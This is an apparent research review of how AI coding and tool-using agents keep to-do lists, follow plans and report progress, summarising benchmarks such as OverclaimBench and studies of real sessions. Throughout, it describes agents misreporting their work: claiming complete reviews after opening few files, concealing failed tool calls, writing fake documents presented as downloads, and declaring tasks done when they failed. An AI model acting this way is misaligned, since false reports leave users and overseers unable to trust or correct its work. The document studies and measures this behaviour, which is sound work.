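*Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an agent's own to-do list. In each of its 380 tasks, an agent must search recordings, pictures and documents, look up further information on the web, and write one or more files to exact specifications. The agents' local mistakes mostly involved misreading the media or searching badly. When agents lost track of the task, they most often left out something the user had asked for.

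They then added a checklist to the harness. The agent starts it from the user's request and, for each requirement, records what would count as completion, what it has found, its progress and what is still missing. The harness shows the latest version to the model in later turns. A second addition makes the agent write down what it has learned from a picture or recording, then removes the original from the context. Wang and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together on two of Google's models.

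| Model | Old media | Score without checklist | Score with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Removed from context | 57.10 | 60.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kept in context | 55.62 | 60.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Removed from context | 63.23 | 64.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept in context | 59.89 | 64.20 |

The checklist raised the score in all four comparisons. For the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it added 1.7 points when the harness removed old media and 4.3 points when the media stayed. This is consistent with the builders' claim that the checklist makes up for a crowded context, although the difference between the two gains was much smaller for Gemini 3 Flash.

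The checklist also saved work. With old media removed, Flash made 25.6 tool calls per task with the checklist and 32.2 without it, and the checklist cut the cost by about a tenth. Flash wrote more text in total, probably because it had to write and update the checklist, but it needed fewer turns (9.4 per task instead of 11.5) and read about 14% fewer tokens.

The scoring rules may favour checklists. An agent that fails to produce even one required file gets zero for the whole task, so a reminder of what it has to deliver can raise its score a lot. Wang and colleagues also designed the checklist after studying failures on the same benchmark they later used to test it, so the gain could be smaller on tasks where agents fail in other ways. They don't give a margin of error for these differences, which makes the 1.7-point difference in particular hard to interpret.

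### Do agents follow a plan at all?

A list can only guide an agent that acts on it. Liu and colleagues measured how closely agents follow plans in 21,120 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. They tested the plan in SWE-agent's standard instructions and their own variations on it, so their results concern plans that an agent is given. An agent may follow its own list more closely, since it presumably writes down what it was already inclined to do.

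The standard plan has four phases: finding the relevant code, writing a test that reproduces the bug, patching the code, and checking the patch with tests. A program assigns each of the agent's actions to a phase or marks it as outside the plan. Liu and colleagues then compute three measures.

Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once. An agent that only reads the code and patches it before submitting has done two of the four planned phases, so it scores 0.5.

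Order compliance is based on when each phase first occurs. Suppose an agent reproduces the bug at step 1, starts reading the code at step 5, patches at step 8 and validates at step 10. In the plan's order, these first occurrences are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence that keeps this order has three of the four numbers (1, 8 and 10), so the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases that appear in either the plan or the run. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that carries out the four planned phases and also runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues point out that running those tests is good practice, so a lower fidelity isn't always a fault.

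The overall score is the cube root of the three measures multiplied together. The agent with the misplaced reproduction phase gets the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.91. The agent that went straight from reading to patching also has an order score of 0.5, because missing phases lower that score too. Its overall score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.63, although it never tested anything. The measures also don't check the quality of the work, so a worthless test counts as validation as much as a good one.

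Compliance with the standard plan varied widely between models, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it least. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, went through the phases in order but added work outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 added hardly anything, but often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

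When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, many agents still worked through most of the same phases, presumably because they had learned to do so in training. All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which kept most of the workflow. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely when they had it. Without it, they often went straight from reading the code to patching it.

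However, each model solved between 4 and 16 tasks only when it had no plan, even after Liu and colleagues excluded tasks whose results changed between identical runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a reproduction test, the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They suspect that in some of these cases the model had seen the solution in its training data.

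### Bad plans and repeated plans

An incomplete plan could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini's success rate fell sharply when Liu and colleagues left validation out of the plan, because the model normally catches its own mistakes in that phase. Skipping the checks that Fan and colleagues call redundant could therefore hurt a model that uses tests to correct its patches more than one whose patches are usually right the first time.

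DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence than the other models' that a bad plan is worse than no plan. R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 cases when its plan left out the reproduction phase, and in 413 cases when the plan simply added a final summary. Adding a summary shouldn't make the programming harder, so much of R1's decline probably reflects difficulty using the tool format reliably.

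In another set of runs, Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan in the context every five steps. All four models solved more tasks than when they saw the same plan only at the start. This is the closest test of recitation in these experiments, because only the repetition changed. The researchers also found that the reminders kept agents from exploring irrelevant parts of the project.

The overall compliance score rose clearly for only one model, DeepSeek-V3. The repetition may have helped the others in ways that a count of phases can't capture, such as keeping them in the right part of the code. The experiment doesn't show whether a detailed list would work as well as a general four-phase plan. The items on an agent's own list are far more likely to go out of date during a bug fix than a plan to find, reproduce, patch and validate.

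### Compliance on harder tasks and its link to success

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that models are less likely to have seen in training. Average compliance fell by 13%. The DeepSeek models in particular moved back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation.

This figure comes from only 31 tasks. The models failed at most of the 266 Python tasks, so Liu and colleagues kept those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This selection leaves out the hardest tasks and makes the rest a poor basis for comparing success with and without the plan, since some model had already solved each of them with the plan.

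Following the plan was associated with success for only some models. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had clearly higher compliance in the runs that solved the task. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 mini tended to comply more in the runs that failed, though this could also be chance. The likely reason is that it follows the plan closely on hard bugs, which it often can't fix.

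A user can't conclude much from an agent following its steps in order. With a model like GPT-5 mini, careful adherence may even be a sign that the task is difficult. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance to monitor agents, but advise against training them to maximize it.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, studied plans that agents write themselves. They had a language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent's actions matched each step of its plan, including any revisions. Their main data came from a system in which a manager agent plans research and passes part of the work to a search agent.

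In 59 of these runs, human reviewers had marked 281 errors. Jia and colleagues classed 65 of them as failures to follow the plan and 14 as faults in the plan itself. Reviewers had rated 52 of the 65 as high impact. At least in this system, agents often wrote an adequate plan but failed to carry it out. A user who reads only the plan can't discover these failures.

The judge found 58 of the 65 adherence errors, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of a human reviewer. But only 52% of the errors it flagged matched one that the reviewers had marked. Jia and colleagues say that the reviewers missed some errors, so the true share of correct flags is probably higher. Liu and colleagues preferred fixed rules because they consider such judges costly and potentially unstable. Fixed rules work for a known sequence like reproduce and patch, but they would be hard to write in advance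 for every item that an agent might put on its own list.

Another judge checks whether each step of a run follows from what came before, and it also looks for to-do items the agent wrote but never completed. Its score combines these with several other kinds of inconsistency, so it gives no separate rate for abandoned items.

### Why the results differ

Model strength relative to the task explains part of the pattern. Without a list, the smallest Nemotron failed most SWE-bench tasks, often because it stopped almost at once, and the list led it to make many more attempts. Haiku 4.5 is small by Anthropic's standards, but it succeeded in 52 of 60 runs on Szeider's hard problems without a list. A list could therefore fix at most eight runs, and it could disrupt many that would have succeeded.

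But strong models gained too when the task had many separate requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a checklist on Wang and colleagues' tasks, in which an agent can do nine things well and forget the tenth. A bug fix, by contrast, usually has one goal and much the same steps every time. A strong model already finds the bug, fixes it and runs the tests by habit, so listing those steps adds little. The number of things an agent could forget may therefore matter more than the length of the task. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied that number while keeping the model and the list the same.

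Keeping a list adds proportionally less overhead on longer tasks. On a puzzle that takes Haiku 18 seconds, writing and updating the list is most of the work. Over 100 turns of debugging, the same overhead is small, and the agent can make up for it by avoiding a few needless searches or test runs.

The lists also differed in design. Szeider's agent kept every old copy in the context, and its items recorded little more than a description, a status and a priority. Fan and colleagues showed the model only the current plan. Wang and colleagues' checklist also stored what the agent had found and what was still missing, and Yan and colleagues' planner revised its document after each round of tests. Only the last two designs, which were richer, gave gains with strong models. The tasks differed too, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the design. The best evidence that design matters is the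 ablation by Yan and colleagues, in which the same planner helped much more when it had access to test results.

These experiments also give some evidence about why a list works when it does. Extra turns plausibly explain the effect on the smallest Nemotron, whose runs became eight times as long. The Gemini models did better in fewer turns, so extra turns can't explain the checklist's effect on them. Repeating the plan seems to help in its own right, judging by the reminders in *From Plan to Action*. But no experiment here had agents write their own list once and never see it again, so none measured how much it helps just to break the task down at the start.

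None of these experiments included the Claude models from which Anthropic removed the list tools in August 2026. Fan and colleagues' results make that decision look reasonable for success on ordinary bug fixes, though the strongest models they tested cost less to run with a list. It is not yet known whether the newest models still gain from a checklist on tasks with many requirements.

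## Tests of whether reported progress matches the work done

The ticks on a to-do list can give the user a false picture of the work in five ways.

- The agent didn't do the item. In the web shop, it ticks "Migrate stored customers" without ever running the script.
- The agent did only part of it. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to enter the host cities of 21 machine learning conferences in a spreadsheet and claimed to have finished after eight.
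- The agent changed the item to fit what it had done. "Run the tests" becomes "Run the payment tests", or the item disappears in the next rewrite.
- The list never included some necessary work. The old provider may still be charging customers for monthly subscriptions, for example, and no item covers cancelling them.
- The items differ in size, so a count of ticks can exaggerate progress.

To see how much size can matter, suppose the six to-do items for the web shop take 0.5, 2, 4, 12, 1 and 0.5 hours, or 20 hours in total, with the migration taking 12. If the agent has finished and ticked everything except the migration, the display accurately shows 5 of 6 items done (83%), but the agent has done only 8 of the 20 hours of work (40%).

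The first two problems are visible in the trajectory. Finding a changed item also requires the earlier versions of the list, and finding a missing item requires comparing the list with the original request.

No published audit seems to have checked the items agents tick off against records of what the agents did, though a limited search could have missed one. Researchers have instead tested two similar kinds of report: the short progress tags that agents attach to their messages during a task, and agents' final accounts of their work.

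### Progress tags during a task

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents report their progress throughout a task and compared each report with the task's true state. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested a checklist of requirements.) They used τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags mean that the agent is still gathering information, that it is ready to act but has changed nothing, that it has changed something but has more to do, or that the task is complete.

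To find the correct tag, a program replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and reads the resulting state. Suppose a customer's phone has two faults and the agent has fixed one. In the replay, the phone's settings have changed but the phone still doesn't work, so the third tag is correct. The phone's state doesn't show whether the agent has gathered enough information, so the program accepts either of the first two tags until that state changes.

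Eleven models attempted all 114 telecom tasks. Four left the tag off at least 90% of the messages that needed one. The other seven included it in at least 93%, and the table shows how often their tags were correct.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
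| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The four OpenAI models are listed in order of release. The older ones were usually wrong partway through a task but more accurate at the end, while the newest was always right partway through and wrong in just over half of its messages after completion. Claude Opus 5, which ran 106 comparable tasks, resembled the newest OpenAI model. Its accuracy was 94.7% partway through and 63.6% after completion.

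Wang and colleagues corrected the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Both models wrapped replies in an extra layer of formatting that hid the tags from the scoring program, and the correction removes that layer. Without it, GPT-6 Astra scores zero at every stage, so a progress display that expected the exact format would have shown none of its correct tags.

Most of the wrong tags understated progress. For the five models that did worst partway through, 82–90% of the incorrect mid-task tags gave a stage before the first change, and the other 10–18% marked the task complete. A model whose mid-task tags are wrong 90% of the time would still falsely report completion in 9–16% of its mid-task messages.

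When Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 used a wrong tag after a task was complete, the tag always named an earlier stage. Some of these errors may reflect a different idea of when a task is complete. The benchmark counts the task as complete as soon as the phone works. In tasks that didn't end with a transfer to a person, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash never used the completed tag until the customer had said something like "it works now". A careful support worker might wait for the same confirmation.

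A second tag from the same run often adds little evidence. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 got every mid-task tag wrong in two thirds of the runs that had at least two. The tags also don't reliably predict the result. In one run, GPT-5.5 tagged both of its mid-task messages incorrectly and then solved the task.

Wang and colleagues ran most of these models with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, but coding agents often use more. In a separate run of 40 tasks, Claude Opus 5 with its default reasoning was right 89% of the time partway through. This does not suggest that reasoning would have changed its result much.

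### The same test with scripted tasks

Researchers can't choose when a report is due in an ordinary run, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks that stop at fixed points, where the model must write the next reply. In one example, a user asks an assistant to move a meeting to Friday and notify the participants. In the script, the meeting has been moved but nobody has been notified. The model should say what comes next and add the tag for unfinished work. It can fail by leaving off the tag, writing it in the wrong format, choosing the wrong tag, or calling the notification tool instead of reporting.

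Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported correctly 29 to 89 percentage points more often when the task was complete than at earlier points. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-35B, which reported correctly 97.9% of the time at the end and 2.9% after the first step. GPT-5.5 was the exception, reporting correctly 54.4% of the time when the task was complete and between 34.5% and 58.2% before that.

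In most of the failures here, the model left out the report or made a tool call instead of reporting. Wrong tags were less common. The equivalent for a to-do list would be an agent that starts on the next item without updating the list, so the list shows less progress than the agent has made. Telling the model the correct stage didn't generally fix the problem, so not knowing the stage can't fully explain the failures. A reminder just before the reply helped by at most 9.3 points.

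False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models when Wang and colleagues took away the tool needed for the remaining step and said that another system was responsible for it. Because they made both changes together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was finished. If the web shop agent lost access to the customer database and learned that a colleague would handle the migration, it might tick off the item for the same reason.

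These scripts make the cause of a failure easier to identify, but the model has not done the earlier work in the conversation. An agent that has just moved a meeting could report it differently from one that has only read that it moved the meeting.

### Reviews that leave files unopened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' final reports using OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing tasks with 100 to 519 files each. Agents audit the security of a billing service, check an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, examine a collection of mathematical proofs, and turn a software team's backlog into a plan. They are asked to explain how they scoped their review. All the files for a task fit within the context of every proprietary model tested, and nothing prevents the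 agent from reading them.

Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these, said nothing about the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. So the agent misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs.

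| Model | Opened every file | False claim | Silent about gap | Admitted gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
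| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files in a release check and said that it had read every one, "not a sample". Its review missed a defect in one of the files it skipped.

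The silent cases are less clear. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them, and a user could easily think it had read them all. But an agent can reasonably write a short brief by searching for the relevant files, and a user may not expect it to open everything. The 52.8% of incomplete runs with an explicit false claim are therefore firmer evidence than the 80.4% figure, which also includes silent runs.

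In another run, Claude Opus 5 reported its progress accurately. It said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed where they came from, and described the main group of unread proofs as a gap in its review.

### How much a missed file matters

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as a disabled fraud alarm. When an agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects it should have found, compared with 32.4% when it opened every file.

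Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8%, but they had warned their users. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. The 1.8-fold difference combines all five tasks, so the different mix of tasks may also account for some of it.

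### How the benchmark counts files and claims

OverclaimBench counts a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file. The line can come from a search result or be seen by a subagent, but a filename alone doesn't count. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol got credit for opening all 240 proofs in one run, although it had seen only 57% of their lines. In 17.8% of the runs counted as opening every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines. A stricter rule would therefore have classed more reviews as incomplete.

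A program counts the opened files, but another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classifies whether the final report claims too much, using the report and the lists of opened and unopened files. To check its consistency, Smyth and colleagues ran it eight times on each of the 774 incomplete runs. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were between a false claim and silence, both of which count as misleading.

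This check can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. The judge's task is fairly easy, though, because it doesn't include working out from the trajectory which files the agent opened.

OverclaimBench shows that false reports are common among current agents on long, tedious reviews, but its rates don't measure how often false reports occur in ordinary work, such as a small bug fix. Smyth and colleagues deliberately created tasks that demand thorough reading, since smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce the problem. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could bias comparisons between models.

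### Does delegating the work help?

Some agents in the main experiment passed part of the reading to subagents. To measure the effect, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%.

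The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage without making agents more honest.

But users were misled less often overall with subagents, in 183 of 600 runs (31%) compared with about 276 of 600 (46%) without them. The incomplete reviews in the two groups also differ. Those that remained after delegation may have had only a few unopened files, which the main agent could easily have overlooked. If a subagent reports that it read its whole share and the main agent accepts this, the final report can be false even though the main agent didn't invent anything. A to-do list shared between agents would have the same weakness if one agent ticked items because another reported them done.

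### Claims of success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded τ²-bench runs from eight model families, looking for runs in which an agent claimed success but the benchmark showed it had failed. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had issued a refund when the database contained no refund. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (35.6%) ended with a false claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

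These percentages leave out successful runs, so a user can't judge from them how far to trust a claim of success. If all 8,146 successful agents also said that they had finished, about 7% of all such claims were false (616 of 8,762, ignoring 361 failures with ambiguous endings). When an agent usually succeeds, most of its claims of success can be true even if it often claims success after failing.

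Agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the phone. This suggests that independent checking makes false claims rarer, but telecom was the only domain with such checking and also differs in other ways.

The reports in Advani's other dataset are more like ticks on a to-do list. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. When an agent stops, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and the benchmark separately tests whether it did the task. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status.

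That figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the dataset. Advani excluded the other two because they always wrote "success" when they stopped, whatever the result, so their status couldn't show the user whether they had succeeded. The models were old ones such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the rate is a poor guide to today's agents, but the example shows that a structured status can be as unreliable as a sentence.

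Advani also found that models are bad at spotting false success. Given one false success from τ²-bench and one real success, the best of his model judges would rate the false one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges were too easily persuaded by confident closing messages. Any study that uses a model as judge therefore calls for caution, though the judge in OverclaimBench has the list of unopened files, which a judge that reads only a conversation lacks.

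### When the agent can't do the task

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 tasks deliberately made impossible to do as asked, so an honest agent would report the problem. Some agents had a broken file-reading tool, some received a file without the information they needed, and others had to download a document without a download tool.

When the agent couldn't read the file, it failed to say so or to give its real source in an average of 62.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the agent couldn't download a document, it concealed the failure in 72.1% of runs. In 22.3% of those runs, it wrote a fake document under the requested name and presented it as the download. When the document had never existed, the share of runs with a fake document rose to 45%.

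Guo and colleagues call a report deceptive if it suggests success when the trajectory shows failure, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. They used GPT-5 to judge the reports. Most of the models they tested now have newer versions.

In the download tasks, the agent also had to do something with the document afterwards. A follow-up experiment on three models removed this second task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus then concealed the failed download in 70% of runs instead of 90%, with a smaller fall for Kimi K2 and almost none for GLM-4.5. This is relevant to to-do lists because they contain many such sequences, in which ticking one item lets the agent move on to the next.

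The required answer format mattered more. Many of the reading tasks required the agent to choose from set options or reply in a fixed structure. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. TodoWrite also has a fixed format, and none of its three statuses is for an item the agent tried and failed to do. The agent can leave such an item in progress or add a new one that explains the problem. A status for failed items might make the agent more likely to report failure, but none of these studies tested that.

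Telling agents not to guess and to report problems also reduced concealment. The rate fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, but Kimi K2 still concealed the problem in half of its runs.

### Does training reward looking finished?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to say they finished work when they didn't. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose two agents each read 150 of 240 proofs. One reports that it skipped 90, and the other reports that it read them all. A grader that sees only the final reports will probably give the second a higher score. Over many tasks, the model could learn to claim that it finished, because the claim scores as well as finishing and takes less work.

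This explanation could also hold if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are short enough for the model always to finish them, every claim of completion in training is true. Training then doesn't teach the model to distinguish finishing a task from saying it has finished, and its first false claims appear when someone gives it a long and tedious task.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This may explain why GPT-5 never concealed the problem in Guo and colleagues' tasks about nonexistent documents. But GPT-5 did conceal the problem in 72.5% of the tasks with a missing download tool, and the newer GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. If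 the training helped, the benefit doesn't seem to have carried over to every kind of task.

Other results fit less well with the idea that models mainly learned to look finished. If they had, their mistakes should mostly exaggerate progress, but most of the wrong tags in Wang and colleagues' experiment understated it, and the newest models were especially slow to say that a task was complete. False claims of success should also become more common as the work gets harder, but Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on easy AppWorld tasks and 70.1% on the hardest.

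These results don't rule out the training explanation. A grader may score the final message and ignore the tags, and Advani's models predate much of today's agent training. But the results suggest that some false reports have simpler causes. An agent may lose track of what it has done, or fail to follow an instruction to report. Guo and colleagues add that a failed tool call often appears in the context as a short line of text, which a model can easily treat as a minor problem.

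Smyth and colleagues say that testing the explanation was beyond the scope of their study. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks and then compare their false claims. The grader would see only the final report for one copy and the full trajectory for the other. None of the studies here ran such a test, so the explanation is plausible but largely untested.

### From final reports to ticks

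The same model ticks off the to-do items and writes the final report, and a basic harness checks neither. An agent that says it has read 240 proofs after opening one could presumably also tick "Read the proofs". There are reasons to expect ticks to be either more or less reliable than final reports.

An agent usually ticks off an item soon after working on it, when the evidence is still near the end of the context. An item is also narrower than the whole task, so the agent has less to keep track of. If training grades only the final result, a model gains little from a false tick.

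However, a tick can't be qualified. In about a fifth of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, agents admitted what they had skipped. To show this on a to-do list, an agent would have to leave the item open, split it in two or reword it. If it ticked the item instead, its list would be misleading even though its final report could be accurate. For these reasons, neither the 80.4% from OverclaimBench nor any other rate here is an estimate of how often ticks are false.

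Two other studies come closer to testing to-do lists, but neither does so directly. One is SPADE-Bench (Bu and colleagues, 2026), which, according to Smyth and colleagues, compares the plan an agent declares with the tool calls it then makes. It uses simulated tools and puts the agent under pressure. Departing from a plan is also different from ticking off work that wasn't done, because an agent can change its plan for good reasons and report the change honestly.

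*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) covers real checklists from nine projects by coding agents, including software, a book revision and the paper itself. Of the 581 tasks listed, 288 were marked as done. In the five completed projects, all 148 tasks were ticked, but the logs also contain 151 entries for problems that were noticed and not fixed. Some of these were probably trivial, but they show that a fully ticked list can leave out known problems. The counts don't show whether the ticked tasks were actually done.

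A direct audit of whether ticked items were done looks feasible. Jia and colleagues already use a judge that compares agents' actions with their plans and classes each planned step as complete, partial or skipped. The judge finds the tool call that should have carried out the step, then checks whether it returned the necessary data and whether the agent used the result. Preparing a call or printing a description of it doesn't count. An auditor could apply the same procedure to every item the agent ticks off, and compare successive versions of the list to find items that the agent reworded or deleted.

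Recordings suitable for such a test may already exist. Smyth and colleagues ran their Claude agents in version 2.1.219 of Claude Code, which predates the release that removed the list tools for the newest models. Some of those agents may therefore have kept to-do lists during the reviews, and their trajectories would show which files they had opened by the time they ticked each item. Recordings of ordinary sessions would be more representative, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) already documents false claims of completion in agents' reports on real coding work.

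## What real sessions and developers' audits show

False reports also turn up in ordinary work, on tasks that weren't designed to provoke them. Researchers checked one report from each of 435 real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. These were agents' written accounts of their work, not ticks on to-do lists, though a few of the recorded cases involve checklists.

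### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. The agent ran inside a code editor in about 60% of the sessions and in a terminal, as Claude Code does, in the rest.

Tang and colleagues looked for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They used GPT-5.4 to read each session and record every such episode, with quotations. Many of the first records criticized agents for things the developer hadn't minded, or for failures that couldn't be confirmed from the log. GPT-5.4 then checked whether the quotations supported each record, which reduced the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine.

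Agents misreported their own work in about 3,640 episodes (22.58%). In about a quarter of those episodes, the agent also broke an explicit instruction. Broken instructions were the most common problem, occurring in 38.33% of all episodes. These instructions included requests to reuse an existing to-do list and to mark tasks as done only after the developer had approved them.

In one episode, a developer asked an agent to recheck a numbered task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent answered that all 10 items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it. The log doesn't show which of the items was wrong, if any. The list may have lacked an item for the database change.

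Developers often discovered a false report when they tried to use what the agent had said was ready. An agent would say that a button worked, or that an upload or deployment had succeeded, and the developer would reply that it had failed.

### False reports that draw no complaint

The 22.58% is a share of complaints. Calculating the rate of false reports would require the total number of reports, but developers have no reason to complain about accurate ones. The complaints also leave out some false reports, because a developer may never notice the error or may fix the code without mentioning it.

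Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes in terminal sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), but complaints about it were about half as frequent per turn in the terminal. Terminal sessions had 0.051 episodes of any kind per turn, and editor sessions had 0.132. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 1.4 complaints about misreporting per 100 turns in the terminal and 2.7 in the editor. We can't tell from these rates which agents report more accurately, because a developer who hands over a large task and leaves may catch fewer errors.

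Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became rarer per turn over the same period, so misreporting may also have become rarer, but more slowly than other problems. The growth is not statistically significant in editor or terminal sessions taken separately, and part of it may come from the increasing number of terminal sessions in the data.

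The exported chat logs may also omit tool calls, because many agents display them outside the chat. An agent that says it updated a file may therefore have done so even if the log contains no edit. Tang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to reject accusations that depended on such missing actions, and these accusations made up 35.68% of the rejected records, or about 4,900. The rule protects agents from false accusations, but it probably also removed some real cases in which an agent claimed work it had never done.

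### What the agents got wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, examines the disputed claims one by one. The researchers started with 1,221 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting, so the two studies aren't independent. They used sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that also records tool calls.

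The researchers kept a case only if the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. An agent may back down to an annoyed user even when it was right, so they also compared each claim with the original request, the tool calls and the results. They could determine what was wrong with 339 of the 395 claims. Two of the researchers classified the claims independently, and their agreement averaged 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

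| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated the success of the task | 235 | 69.3% |
| – a required part was missing | 110 | 32.4% |
| – the result failed under a condition it should have handled | 71 | 20.9% |
| – the agent inferred success from an intermediate step | 56 | 16.5% |
| It misreported a number, an action or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
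| It gave an unsupported or incorrect technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong source, place or version | 28 | 8.3% |

Some claims fall into more than one row. The shares cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. A missing feature is easier to notice than a wrong explanation.

In one of the cases with a missing part, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and accept. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result to a server, and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project, and the pull request drew its changes from the contributor's own copy, so the pull request wasn't updated.

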